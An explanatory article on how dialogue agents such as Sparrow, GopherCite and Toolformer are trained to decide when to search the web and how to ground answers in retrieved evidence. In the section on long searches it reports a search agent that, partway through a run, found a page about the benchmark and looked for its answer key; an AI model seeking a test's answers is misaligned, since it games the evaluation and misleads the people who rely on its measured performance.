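# Training dialogue agents to decide when to search the web and how to use what they find

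## What a dialogue agent with web search has to learn

A dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Many such agents can now search the web during a conversation. Before each reply, the agent must decide whether to send a query to a search engine and, if it does, how much to rely on the text it gets back. Developers can write instructions for both decisions, but most of the behaviour comes from training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the training of Sparrow, a research agent from the AI laboratory DeepMind.

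### Language models and their training

The agent is built around a language model, a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The starting text is called the prompt. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the instructions, earlier turns and search results that the agent uses must all fit within it.

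Developers set the model's internal numbers, its weights, by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The weights come to encode many facts. The facts a model can state without looking anything up are its parametric knowledge, or memory. This knowledge doesn't cover events after the training text was collected, such as last week's news. It also has gaps, where the model may still produce a fluent, plausible sentence that is wrong.

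Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour that the developers want. Good examples are expensive to write, though, and no program can check whether a reply in a conversation was a good one. Hence reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at several replies to the same message and pick the best. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each reply a score. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described in *WebGPT*, the scores r of two replies A and B translate into a probability that a person prefers A:

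P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

People would be equally likely to choose either of two replies with the same score, and would choose a reply that scores two points higher than the other about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model over many trials so that its replies earn higher scores.

### One turn of a conversation

With a search engine attached, a single turn goes like this:

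1. The model reads the conversation so far.
2. It makes the search decision: query or direct reply.
3. If it is going to search, it writes a query.
4. The search engine returns text, and the software around the model places that text in the context window. This text is the evidence.
5. The model writes its reply.

A grounded answer is a reply written with evidence in the context and meant to be based on it, while an ungrounded answer comes from memory alone. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the turn in much the same way for today's commercial assistants, which often send several queries where Sparrow sent one.

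In Sparrow, each turn is one continuous text with a label before each part. In an example from Glaese and colleagues, a user asks for the tallest building in the European Union. The question is followed by a labelled search query, a Wikipedia passage about the Varso Tower in Warsaw, and Sparrow's reply with the tower's name and height. The model writes the query and the reply, and Google Search supplies the passage. Deciding whether to search therefore means choosing which label comes next.

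In a conversation of 9 September 2022 about the International Space Station, a user asks Sparrow when the current expedition launched. Sparrow gives the date as 30 March 2022 and shows a passage from Wikipedia's page on Expedition 67. The user then asks, "What do they do up there?" That question would make a poor search query on its own, because only the earlier turns show that "they" are the astronauts and "up there" is the station. Sparrow still retrieves an article on an astronaut's daily routine and uses it to answer, listing science experiments, monitoring projects, medical tests and upkeep of the station. The published figure leaves out the search query, but it must have included something from the earlier turns.

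The user then mentions having always wanted to be an astronaut and asks whether Sparrow would go. Sparrow replies, without citing any evidence, that it is a computer program and can't go anywhere. A web page could not have improved this answer, because the question is about Sparrow itself and one of the rules its developers trained it on forbids pretending to be human.

The first answer contains a small slip. The user asked about a launch, but in the Wikipedia passage, 30 March is the day the expedition began, when a Soyuz spacecraft left the station. Three of the crew had launched on another Soyuz on 18 March. The answer is defensible, since the members of an expedition don't all launch together. The search found the right page, so any error came from how the agent read it.

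### Two skills, and why they interact

A dialogue agent can search well but use the results badly, or the reverse. In one of the sample conversations that DeepMind released with the Sparrow paper, a user asked whether Sparrow knew any vegan recipes. Sparrow sensibly searched and found a page of 85, but replied that as a computer program it didn't know any, though it could help find some. When the user asked again, for something with chickpeas, Sparrow named the first dish in its new search result, an avocado chickpea salad, but added a list of ingredients, most of which don't appear in the passage shown.

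Ordinary text teaches a model neither when to search nor how to use the results. Nakano and colleagues, who connected the language model GPT-3 to a text-based browser, pointed out that a model trained only on natural language has not learned the format of a valid command. A few examples in a prompt largely fix this. Deciding when to search is harder to learn because the right choice depends on what the particular model's weights contain, and web pages don't include that information. Writers also rarely mention when they stopped to look something up.

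Ordinary text supplies much of the groundwork for using evidence. Nakano and colleagues relied on GPT-3 for reading comprehension and the ability to compose an answer. But ordinary text doesn't teach a model to stay within a given passage, because next-token training rewards a likely continuation whether the passage or the model's memory made it likely. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) measured how much training adds. Their system GopherCite, also from DeepMind, answers a question and quotes a source for the answer. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them of the whole answer. On questions from a Reddit forum that ask for explanations, the underlying model with only a prompt passed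 both tests 21% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the figure was 46% for the model's first answer and 67% when a reward model picked the best of sixteen. The margins of error are six to eight points, much smaller than the gains.

The two skills also depend on each other. Write Q_s for the expected quality of the reply if the agent searches, Q_d for the expected quality if it replies directly, and c for the cost of the search in time and money. A search is worth making when

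Q_s − Q_d > c

and Q_s depends on how well the model uses what it finds. A model that ignores its evidence gains nothing by searching. A model that copies out whatever it finds should keep away from the search engine wherever its memory is better than the typical web page. And a model that never searches gets no practice with search results at all. Training either skill moves the target for the other.

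Sparrow's developers used the same human preferences to teach it both when to search and how to use what it found. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains that participants compared answers with and without evidence, so their preferences also carried information about when evidence is needed. A lot of later work uses a less informative signal, an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what a model learns about searching from that signal alone. In 23% of its runs, their smaller agent, with 3 billion weights, failed to search, repeated a query word for word, or issued a malformed one. Those runs ended in the right answer 20% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest.

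Part of that gap may come from hard questions, which could produce both bad searches and wrong answers. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They first rewarded the agent only for retrieving text that contained the answer, then for answering correctly. Faulty runs fell to 7%, the share of runs that retrieved the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%, and accuracy was 8.0% higher than that of agents trained with the outcome reward alone. Teaching searching and answering separately therefore seems to help, at least for small models. However, Wang and colleagues used single factual questions, where failing to search is usually a mistake, while in a conversation the agent is often right not to search.

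### True, supported, caused by the source

An answer is true if it matches the facts. It is supported if the source shown is enough to verify it. It is caused by the source if the model gave that answer because of what the source contains. A reply with a citation may not have all three properties, though people tend to assume it does.

In another of DeepMind's sample conversations, Sparrow gives a true answer that its evidence doesn't support. A user asks why the Earth's circumference is greater around the equator than around the poles, and Sparrow explains that the Earth is flattened at the poles and bulges at the equator. The developers marked the answer as true and its evidence as mostly unsupportive, though DeepMind warns that these markings are cursory. The Wikipedia passage gave the polar circumference and a note on Eratosthenes but didn't mention a bulge, so the explanation presumably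 came from what the model learned in training.

An answer can be supported by its source and still be false. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, and raters judged the answer plausible and supported. The question comes from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues found that 59% of GopherCite's answers on this test were supported and plausible, but only 22% were both truthful and informative. The underlying model, without search, was truthful more often (31% against 22%), though it also gave more answers that told the user nothing. Menick and colleagues point out that hardly any page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow. Requiring a quote can therefore push a model towards a false answer when the true one is rarely written down. GopherCite did correctly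 answer a question about the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, which existing articles debunk.

It is harder to tell whether a cited document influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already known the answer and then cited a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so only an experiment can distinguish them. Menick and colleagues had earlier acknowledged that they did not try to guarantee that GopherCite's quotation was the reason for its claim.

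Wallat and colleagues took a few words from a model's answer, appended them to a passage the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In 57% of cases the citation moved to the altered passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model with stricter counting and found much lower rates of 9% to 15% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model using outcome rewards did no better than the original. The test would probably have detected an improvement of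 seven percentage points or more.

This test supports only a limited conclusion, because the Ledger article was still in the context on the second run and may well have produced the answer. The citation can therefore point to the wrong place. To find out whether an answer came from the evidence or from memory, an experimenter has to change the fact in the source and see whether the answer changes.

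### From single answers to long searches

WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021, learned to browse from about 6,000 human demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons between answers. It answered single questions rather than holding a conversation. In 2022, Google's LaMDA and Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3 wrote their own search queries during dialogue, but Glaese and colleagues note that none of them used reinforcement learning. GopherCite, presented in March 2022, did use reinforcement learning, but it sent the user's question to Google unchanged. Sparrow, which followed in September, combined dialogue, model-written queries and reinforcement learning.

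By 2025 the usual design had changed. Search-R1, R1-Searcher and DeepResearcher, which Wang and colleagues take as typical, learn by outcome reward to reason, search, read and search again before they answer. The searches have since become very long. In October 2026 *LexiHorizon* (2026) reported a method for keeping such training stable over long searches, using a 9-billion-parameter model, and *Long-MDR* (2026) showed a run in which an agent made 75 tool calls to answer one question about an image. At the thirtieth call, a search result led the agent to a page about the benchmark the question came from, and it looked for the answer key. Since the twelfth call it had also been searching for details of the scene, among other lines of inquiry. Those searches led to an image search for a particular hotel, after which it finally answered correctly.

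## Starting from a prompted model

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model shows at least occasionally, so developers need another way to get the model to start searching. The easiest is a prompt with worked examples. The model continues the patterns in its context, so a few examples of a search followed by an answer will usually lead it to do the same, with no change to its weights.

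### Fifteen examples and a search engine

In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) tried this on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. Their prompt contained fifteen examples, each with labelled parts for the evidence, question and answer. In one example, the evidence is a short description of the novel *Life of Pi*, the question is what the tiger is called, and the answer is Richard Parker. The prompt ended with a new evidence paragraph and a new question, and Gopher filled in the answer.

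The software around Gopher did the searching. It sent each question to Google word for word, split the top 20 pages into six-sentence paragraphs, and ranked the paragraphs by how closely their words matched the question. Gopher then generated four answers from each of the top 50 paragraphs, for a total of 200 candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues first chose the answer to which Gopher assigned the highest probability given the question and the paragraph. They also tried a combined score that included how well the paragraph matched the question and how probable the question was given the paragraph and the answer.

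The table shows results on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the wording of a reference answer.

| What Gopher answered from | One answer | Best of 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| Google paragraphs, simple score | 23.1 (no scoring needed) | 32.7 |
| Google paragraphs, combined score | – | 38.4 |
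| The correct passage | – | 61.7 |

With one paragraph and one answer, the evidence added only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit came from trying many paragraphs and choosing well among the results.

The last gap, between 38.4 and 61.7, shows how much lower Gopher scored when the right passage wasn't picked out for it. Google's search results can't explain most of that gap, because the right answer appeared somewhere in the 50 paragraphs for 85% of the questions. Gopher could often answer correctly from a good passage, but the system was bad at identifying which of its 200 answers came from one. Some of the right answers in the 50 paragraphs will be there by coincidence, such as the right year in an unrelated sentence. The 61.7 may also be slightly too high, since a reference answer is likely to share its wording with the passage that the dataset supplies for it, but neither effect seems likely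 to account for 23 points.

The prompt may be partly responsible. All fifteen examples used the dataset's own correct passage as evidence, so the prompt never showed Gopher what to do with a useless one. Gopher mostly copied its answers from the evidence, and on Natural Questions 89% of them appeared in the paragraph it had been given. With the simple score, accuracy began to fall once the pool of paragraphs grew past a certain size. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that Gopher gave high probabilities to wrong answers because they appeared in the paragraphs.

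Putting the question before the evidence in the prompt lowered scores on all four datasets tested. The researchers guess that this is because the evidence then separates the question from the answer, and language models struggle to use information from further back in the context.

Evidence from Google helped Gopher most on questions about facts from 2021 or later, after its training data ended. It raised the score on these questions from 15.8 to 22.4, but there were only 80 of them, so the difference is about five answers. Even with Google, Gopher did worse on them than on the full set (28.1), and Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that outdated facts in its weights interfered.

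This system ran a search for every question, always using the question itself as the query. That works acceptably when the question is self-contained. On HotpotQA, whose questions link several facts, the retrieved paragraphs contained the right answer only 55.5% of the time. Searching this way would hardly work for a follow-up such as "What do they do up there?"

### Sparrow's two prompts

Glaese and colleagues applied the idea to dialogue when they built Sparrow. They wrote two prompts for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to get one agent that never searched and another that always did.

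The prompt without search describes Sparrow as respectful, polite and inclusive, then gives fifteen sample exchanges that cover manners as much as facts. In them, Sparrow declines to compare two presidents, explains that it has no family, refers a user with a tingling leg to a doctor, and says it has no way of knowing what day it is.

The evidence prompt adds two roles to the conversation, Search Query and Search Result. It also states today's date, allows the model to use Google when needed, and instructs it to include only information that the results support. For the agent that always searched, the software added the Search Query label instead of letting the model choose whether to search.

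Nine example exchanges come after the instructions, and most demonstrate something the instructions leave out. The user first asks about the colour of the sky, and Sparrow answers from memory. The user then asks "Why?" and the search query is "why is sky blue". This shows that a query must include whatever the user left unsaid. The search result mentions Rayleigh scattering. When the user asks who "Raleigh" was, the query uses the correct spelling from the earlier text.

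Next the user asks about today's weather without naming a place. Sparrow asks for the location before searching. When the user replies "I'm in London", it combines the two messages into the query "weather in london today". The user later asks what year Big Ben was transported from Paris. Sparrow leaves the false premise out of its query, "big ben", and uses the result to tell the user that the bell was never in Paris. When the user then asks who designed "the tower", Sparrow includes the name Big Ben in its query.

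Two other exchanges deal with matters of opinion. When asked why the Nobel Prize is so prestigious, Sparrow says that it has no personal opinions and reports information from a BBC article. It does much the same when asked which sports suit hot weather.

The examples don't follow the instructions perfectly. In the Nobel exchange, Sparrow adds that the prize is really hard to get, which isn't in the BBC passage. In the weather exchange, it calls 16 degrees the daytime maximum, though the search result doesn't include that label. A model that learns by continuing a pattern could also learn to add unsupported details like these.

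Seven of the nine exchanges in the evidence prompt contain a search, so it is also a poor guide to when a search is unnecessary. Glaese and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for the search decision, in which the agent issues a query for factual questions and replies directly to small talk.

When the prompted model searched at every turn, raters judged 61% of its replies to factual questions to be both supported and plausible. That is well short of reliable, but it provides enough good replies to be useful for training. The first comparisons used to train Sparrow included replies from both prompts.

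### Raters as a filter

Menick and colleagues used prompted answers more directly, as text for GopherCite to imitate. They needed answers that came with a page title and an exact quotation, and no good collection existed. They could convert Natural Questions into this form with a template, but models trained on the result gave poor answers with little variety. So they showed Gopher a few handwritten examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidates.

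The examples taught Gopher to pick decent evidence, but it had trouble copying longer quotations exactly. Menick and colleagues solved this with constrained sampling, which blocked every token that would have departed from the retrieved text while Gopher was writing a quotation. For questions that called for longer explanations, Gopher wrote only the answer, and a program then found the passage on the page most similar to it.

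Human contractors judged the candidates, and Menick and colleagues kept about 5,000 that were both supported and plausible. They fine-tuned Gopher on these for just 60 steps of 128 examples each. They stopped when Gopher's predictions on held-out examples no longer improved, to preserve the original model's variety and general abilities. After this short training, Gopher could quote new pages perfectly about 75% of the time with the blocking switched off.

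Fine-tuning did less for the quality of the answers. On the explanation questions from Reddit, 36% of the fine-tuned model's first answers were supported and plausible, against 21% for Gopher with a prompt and constrained sampling. But prompting reached 42% when a program picked the evidence for each answer and chose one answer from eight. Given margins of error of six or seven points, fine-tuning had perhaps only matched careful prompting.

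The usual alternative is to have people demonstrate the task, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT. Menick and colleagues call demonstrations standard but expensive. A demonstrator has to find the sources and write the answer, while a rater only has to read an answer and a quotation. But raters must read many bad answers for each one they keep, so rating saves less work than this comparison suggests.

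Filtering is also limited to what the model produces. If the model gets a question wrong every time, raters have no correct answer to keep, so the question adds nothing to the training set. The model has the most to learn on these questions, and a human demonstrator could have answered some of them.

However, demonstrations can teach a model to search at the wrong times, because they reflect what the demonstrator knows rather than what the model knows. A demonstrator who is a chemist, for example, might answer a chemistry question directly when the model would need to search, and search for a football score that the model remembers.

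Models learn habits from both kinds of data. Every example that Menick and colleagues kept contained an answer, so GopherCite learned to answer everything. They had to add abstention separately, by replacing an answer with "I don't know" if its reward-model score was too low. In some of WebGPT's demonstrations, people dodged the question, so the model had a chance to learn when to do the same.

### Searches that make text easier to predict

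In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta built a training set by having a model find out for itself which searches it needed. They used no raters and wrote only a few examples by hand for each tool. The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, and its tools were a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system, a calculator, a calendar and a translator.

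They started from ordinary web text. A prompt led GPT-J to propose places where a tool call might help, and the software carried out each call. Schick and colleagues then measured how well GPT-J could predict the words that actually came next, with and without the result. Their measure is the loss, a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the following tokens:

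L(z) = −Σ w_t · log p(x_t | z, earlier text)

Here z is whatever the model sees about the call, x_t is the token t places after the call's position in the text, and a lower loss means a better prediction. The weights w_t are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the next five tokens and zero after that, so a call has to help right where it stands. Schick and colleagues kept a call if

min[L(no call), L(call without result)] − L(call with result) ≥ τ

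where τ is a threshold. The comparison with a call whose result is missing excludes cases where the wording of the query gives the game away by itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next five tokens in a sentence begin with the length of the Nile. Without a call, the model gives the two tokens that make up the number probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, and each of the three after that 0.5. The loss is 2.43. Given only the question "What is the length of the Nile?", the model raises the first probability to 0.02, and the loss falls to 2.20. Adding the answer raises the first two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.57. The call's score is therefore 2.20 − 0.57 = 1.63, so a threshold of 1 would keep it and a threshold of 2 would discard it. In Schick and colleagues' data, a real call about the length of the Nile scored 2.08.

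This is close to the rule that a search is worth making when it improves the reply enough to justify the resources it uses, except that the improvement is in predicting somebody else's text. The threshold doesn't represent those resources either, and Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores them. They set the threshold separately for each tool to get enough examples. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduces the number of examples with Wikipedia searches from 207,241 to 13,944.

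The criterion also accepts some useless searches. For a web page containing the phrase "catch this fast train to success", GPT-J generated a Wikipedia search that returned a passage about a song called "Fast Train". The passage was unhelpful but still scored 0.92. Schick and colleagues suggest that a little such noise may be useful because it discourages the model from blindly following every result.

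After fine-tuning on the surviving calls, the model had learned, to some extent, when it needed a tool. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, it called a tool for 40% of the items. It scored 44.3% on the items it answered directly, compared with 34.9% on the whole set with tools switched off, so it tended to answer directly when it was more likely to be right. But it called tools too rarely on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, where it made a call only 8.5% of the time. Schick and colleagues therefore had the software start a call whenever the token that begins one was among the ten most likely next tokens. This raised the WebQuestions score from 19.3% to 26.3%, but the model now used a tool, mostly Wikipedia search, for every question, so it was no longer deciding when to call one.

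Toolformer can't follow one search with a better one. Schick and colleagues sampled each call independently, so the training text contains no example of a failed query followed by a corrected one. Ordinary web pages also contain few of the situations that Sparrow's prompt covers, such as a user who has forgotten to name a city.

### Larger models as teachers

The search agents of 2026 need the long sequences that Toolformer lacks, and their developers mostly get them from other models. A strong model that can already use tools works through thousands of questions, and software records each run as a trajectory containing its queries, results and final answer. A smaller model then learns to imitate the best trajectories. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

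*IterSynth* (2026) used a Qwen model with 397 billion weights as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student. The developers repaired invalid tool calls, removed invented reasoning steps and kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer, about 10,000 in all. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) describes a smaller set of 2,301 runs for research on web videos, with an average of about eight tool calls each. A language model did the filtering that raters had done for GopherCite, removing runs that were aimless, repetitive or unsupported by the evidence.

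The questions are often synthetic as well. *REDSearcher* (2026) builds them from networks of linked facts drawn from Wikipedia and other sources, and tries to scatter the necessary facts over several pages. It discards any question that a model can answer without tools, whose answer doesn't appear in the top 50 search results, or that a strong search agent never gets right in several attempts. When people checked 500 of the remaining questions, more than 85% passed. *REDSearcher* keeps one correct trajectory per question from the teacher's runs and drops trajectories with many failed tool calls. Fine-tuning leaves the search results out of the loss, so the student learns to write queries and answers but isn't trained to generate the text of web pages.

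Checking the final answer is much cheaper than paying raters, and it works for runs too long for a person to read comfortably. But it is less precise, because a correct answer can come from a lucky guess, or from the teacher's memory after a string of pointless searches, and the student will still imitate those searches. This is presumably why *VideoResearchAgent* and *IterSynth* have filters for the intermediate steps.

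The prompted model's ability still limits the data it can produce, as it did for GopherCite's first data, though a stronger model raises that limit. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) had to remove every question for which its prompted models produced no correct run.

These methods also teach the student little about when not to search. *REDSearcher* excludes questions that a model can answer from memory, and *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, starts from obscure subjects to avoid them too. Such questions are poor practice for searching, but a student trained without them sees hardly any cases where it should reply directly, and those are common in ordinary conversation.

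Fine-tuning can also pass on the teacher's flaws. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search within images, reused 7,267 trajectories from an earlier project. Some contained stock phrases for recovering from a mistake, or long sentences that the teacher had repeated. The student learned these patterns and fell into endless loops of them when it ran on its own. Removing the trajectories they dominated, along with the longest ones, left 6,057. Versions of the student with a lower fine-tuning loss were often the ones that looped, so *HaPRL* instead ran each version on 20 new prompts and chose the one that behaved best.

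## From conversation to query to evidence in the prompt

A grounded answer depends on both the search query and the evidence it returns, so a mistake in either can spoil the answer even if the model interprets the evidence well.

### Why a follow-up makes a bad query

A search engine receives the query but not the conversation it came from. *ConvSearch-R1* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways a message can depend on earlier turns. It can leave words out ("And in winter?"), be ambiguous, or refer back with a word like "they" (coreference).

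Zhu and colleagues tested how well search works when the query is the user's message exactly as typed. They used two collections of conversations, QReCC and TopiOCQA, where the topic often changes partway through. Each question in these collections comes with a passage that answers it, so a program can check how high a search ranks that passage. BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, placed the right passage in the top ten results for only 4% of the questions in TopiOCQA and 11% in QReCC. A neural search method, which compares meanings instead of exact words, did so for 7.5% and 15.7%, respectively.

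The model therefore has to rewrite the message as a query that makes sense on its own. A prompt with examples can teach this to some extent, as Sparrow's did, but researchers have also trained models specifically to do it.

### Learning queries from people

One approach is to record people searching while they chat. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2022) paired crowdworkers. One played a character with an interest, such as tennis. The other, called the wizard, discussed that interest and could search the web before each message, clicking on any useful sentences. The pairs produced 9,633 conversations with 48,375 searches. Wizards searched on 85% of their turns, usually once. That probably overstates how often a conversation needs a search, because the researchers screened workers partly on whether they used the search engine.

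Each search provides a training example, with the conversation so far as the input and the wizard's query as the target. Komeili and colleagues trained one model to predict the queries and another, based on the 400-million-weight BART-Large, to write a reply from the conversation and five retrieved pages.

Crowdworkers then chatted with this system, using live results from Bing, and with a version of BART-Large trained on the same conversations but without search. They marked about 750 replies from each. The searching system did better on every measure:

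- They judged 76.1% of its replies consistent, against 66.5% without search.
- They found 81.4% engaging, against 69.9%.
- They found 46.5% knowledgeable, against 38.6%.
- They marked 5.3% as factually incorrect, against 7.1%.

The difference in factual errors is about 14 replies and could easily be due to chance. The evidence that search made the conversations more interesting and coherent is stronger than the evidence that it made them more accurate.

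A good query also needs a good search engine. When Komeili and colleagues used their query generator to search their own index of a web snapshot, the system predicted the wizards' replies slightly worse than the model without search did. When they used Bing to find pages in the same snapshot, the system predicted the replies better.

The query generator also made mistakes, sometimes leaving out an essential search term. Other errors came after a successful search. In one conversation, the system mixed up facts from its sources and said that Bruno Mars had worked on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", when he had actually worked with her on other songs.

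### Learning queries from what they find

A model that imitates people's queries doesn't learn whether those queries work. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a model with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning, and used no human rewrites at all. The model first wrote queries from a prompt with a few examples, and they fine-tuned it on the ones that ranked the right passage first. After that, each new query earned a reward R that depended on the rank r of the right passage:

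- R = 2 − (r − 1)/9 for ranks 1 to 10
- R = (100 − r)/90 for ranks 11 to 100
- R = 0 for anything lower

A query earns a reward of 2 if the passage ranks first, 1 if it ranks tenth, and 0.5 if it ranks 55th. Even a query that moves the passage from 80th place to 40th earns more. If only the top three places counted, most early attempts would earn nothing and the model would have little to learn from.

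The table shows results with BM25. For the rank score, each question gets 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and 0 otherwise. These values are averaged over all questions and multiplied by 100. The other columns show the percentage of questions with the right passage in the top ten.

| Query | TopiOCQA, rank score | TopiOCQA, top ten | QReCC, rank score | QReCC, top ten |
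|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message as typed | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Rewritten by a person | – | – | 39.8 | 62.7 |
| Rewritten by the model before training | 8.8 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 42.3 |
| Rewritten by the model after training | 35.2 | 57.8 | 56.5 | 76.3 |

The trained model put the right passage near the top more often than human rewriters did. However, the human rewrites brought it into the top 100 for 98.5% of the QReCC questions, compared with 88.1% for the trained model.

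Zhu and colleagues think that people's rewrites don't suit the search method. One case they examined suggests that fuller rewrites suit it better. A user had asked two questions in one message, and early in training the model left out the first, so the right passage didn't reach the top 100. Later the model covered both questions and added made-up passages of the kind that might answer them, and the right passage ranked first.

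Padding a query like this gives BM25 more words to match, but it may not work as well with a commercial search engine. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) point out in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* that those engines are designed for people, who type only a few words.

A made-up passage also comes from the model's memory, so it may contain the wrong names and terms. *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (Coelho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model see search results before settling on a query. The agent, built on a model with 4 billion weights, can search up to five times for a single user message. After each search it sees the top five passages and can then write a standalone question, reword the query, write a made-up passage or stop. The reward is the same as Zhu and colleagues' and depends only on the last query.

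The prompt and reward don't set an order for these steps, but the agent settled into one, always starting with a standalone question and usually ending with a made-up passage. On TopiOCQA its rank score was 41.4, compared with 34.3 for a version trained to write a single query. On QReCC the gain was smaller, from 56.3 to 57.2. The share of questions with the right passage in the top ten hardly changed on either collection, so the extra searches mainly moved the right passages higher within the top ten, which still helps an agent that bases its reply on only one or two results.

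The agent's made-up passages depended on what it had read, but it wasn't just copying a retrieved passage and searching for it again. The typical made-up passage shared no run of eight words with anything retrieved. When Coelho and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones for an unrelated question, a similar score for the top three results fell from 40.6 to 25.3. The single-query version scored 32.5, so irrelevant text left the agent worse off than reading nothing.

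The extra searches take a lot of compute. The agent averaged 4.9 searches per message on TopiOCQA, nearly the maximum, and 2.9 on QReCC. The reward has no penalty for extra searches, and Coelho and colleagues suggest adding one.

These methods train only the query. Lupart, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2025), in *ChatR1*, trained one model, also with 3 billion weights, both to search and to answer within a conversation. Their reward has two parts:

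R = F1(answer, reference answer) + α · max F1(query, human rewrite)

F1 measures how many words two texts share, α sets the weight of the second part, and the maximum is over all the queries the model sent for that message. The second part raised the F1 of the answers from 24.4 to 29.4 on TopiOCQA and from 27.0 to 28.0 on QReCC, but not on a set of conversations about government documents (26.4 to 26.0).

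Rewarding similarity to human rewrites makes sense because the rewrites show what the user meant, which is hard to infer when the topic keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues found that human rewrites make mediocre queries, but the reward counts only the query closest to the rewrite, so the model can word its other queries however it likes.

Lupart and colleagues also tried rewriting each question before passing it to a search agent trained on rewritten questions. That pipeline scored 20.1 on TopiOCQA, lower than their model scored even without the query reward, probably because an agent working from a rewritten question can't correct the rewriter's errors in interpreting the conversation.

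### How Sparrow turns a web page into evidence

Sparrow writes its query by continuing the transcript after the label "Search Query". The software then does the rest, in steps that Glaese and colleagues describe in detail:

1. It sends the query to Google with the SafeSearch filter on. It leaves out pages from Reddit, because some of the test questions came from there.
2. It downloads the pages Google returns and converts them to plain text.
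3. Google supplies a short snippet with each result. The software looks for this snippet in the page's text using a fuzzy match, which tolerates small differences in wording.
4. If the match scores at least 0.75, the software cuts out a fragment of no more than 500 characters. The fragment starts up to 100 characters before the snippet, and where possible the software trims it to begin with a new sentence or paragraph.
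5. If the match scores below 0.75, the software discards the page's text and uses Google's snippet alone. This can happen because the snippet is out of date, or because it came from a part of the page that the conversion removed.
6. The software adds the page title and one fragment to the transcript, and the model writes its reply.

The fragment is short because Sparrow's context window holds only 2,048 tokens. The evidence prompt is around 900 words and probably takes up more than half of that space.

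The table shows an invented example of a transcript in this format, leaving out the prompt.

| Label | Text | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| User | Which bird migrates the furthest? | The user |
| Sparrow | The Arctic tern. | The model |
| User | How long do they live? | The user |
| Search Query | arctic tern lifespan | The model |
| Search Results | Page title: Arctic tern. The birds usually return to breed in the colony where they hatched. Many Arctic terns live for 15 to 30 years. They feed mainly on small fish, which they catch by diving. | Google and the software |
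| Sparrow | Many of them live for 15 to 30 years. | The model |

If Google's snippet was the sentence about lifespan, the sentence before it comes from the 100 characters of leading text. In the real format, each label has a blank line before it and a colon after it. The model ends its reply by starting another label, and the software cuts the text off there, whichever label it is.

If the user then asks whether terns live longer than puffins, Sparrow needs a single fragment that covers both birds to answer from evidence. It can draft several replies from different fragments and show the best one, but it can't combine two fragments in one reply. Glaese and colleagues call this a key limitation. The procedure also relies heavily on Google's snippet, so an answer elsewhere on the page never reaches the model. Sparrow also often copies its fragment word for word.

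### Boiling several pages down to a sentence

Some systems read more text and then condense it. Meta's SeeKeR, built by Shuster and colleagues, uses the same model three times for each reply. The model first writes a search query, which it learned to do from searches that Komeili and colleagues collected. It then reads up to five pages and picks out one or more relevant phrases or sentences, called the knowledge response. Finally, it writes the reply from the conversation and the knowledge response, without the pages. The second step is essentially copying, and its training data includes the sentences that wizards clicked on and several sets of questions with known answers.

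Crowdworkers compared SeeKeR with two earlier Meta chatbots of about the same size. BlenderBot 1 doesn't search, while BlenderBot 2 searches but writes its reply directly from the pages it finds. The table gives the percentage of replies that fit each description, based on about 800 ratings per system.

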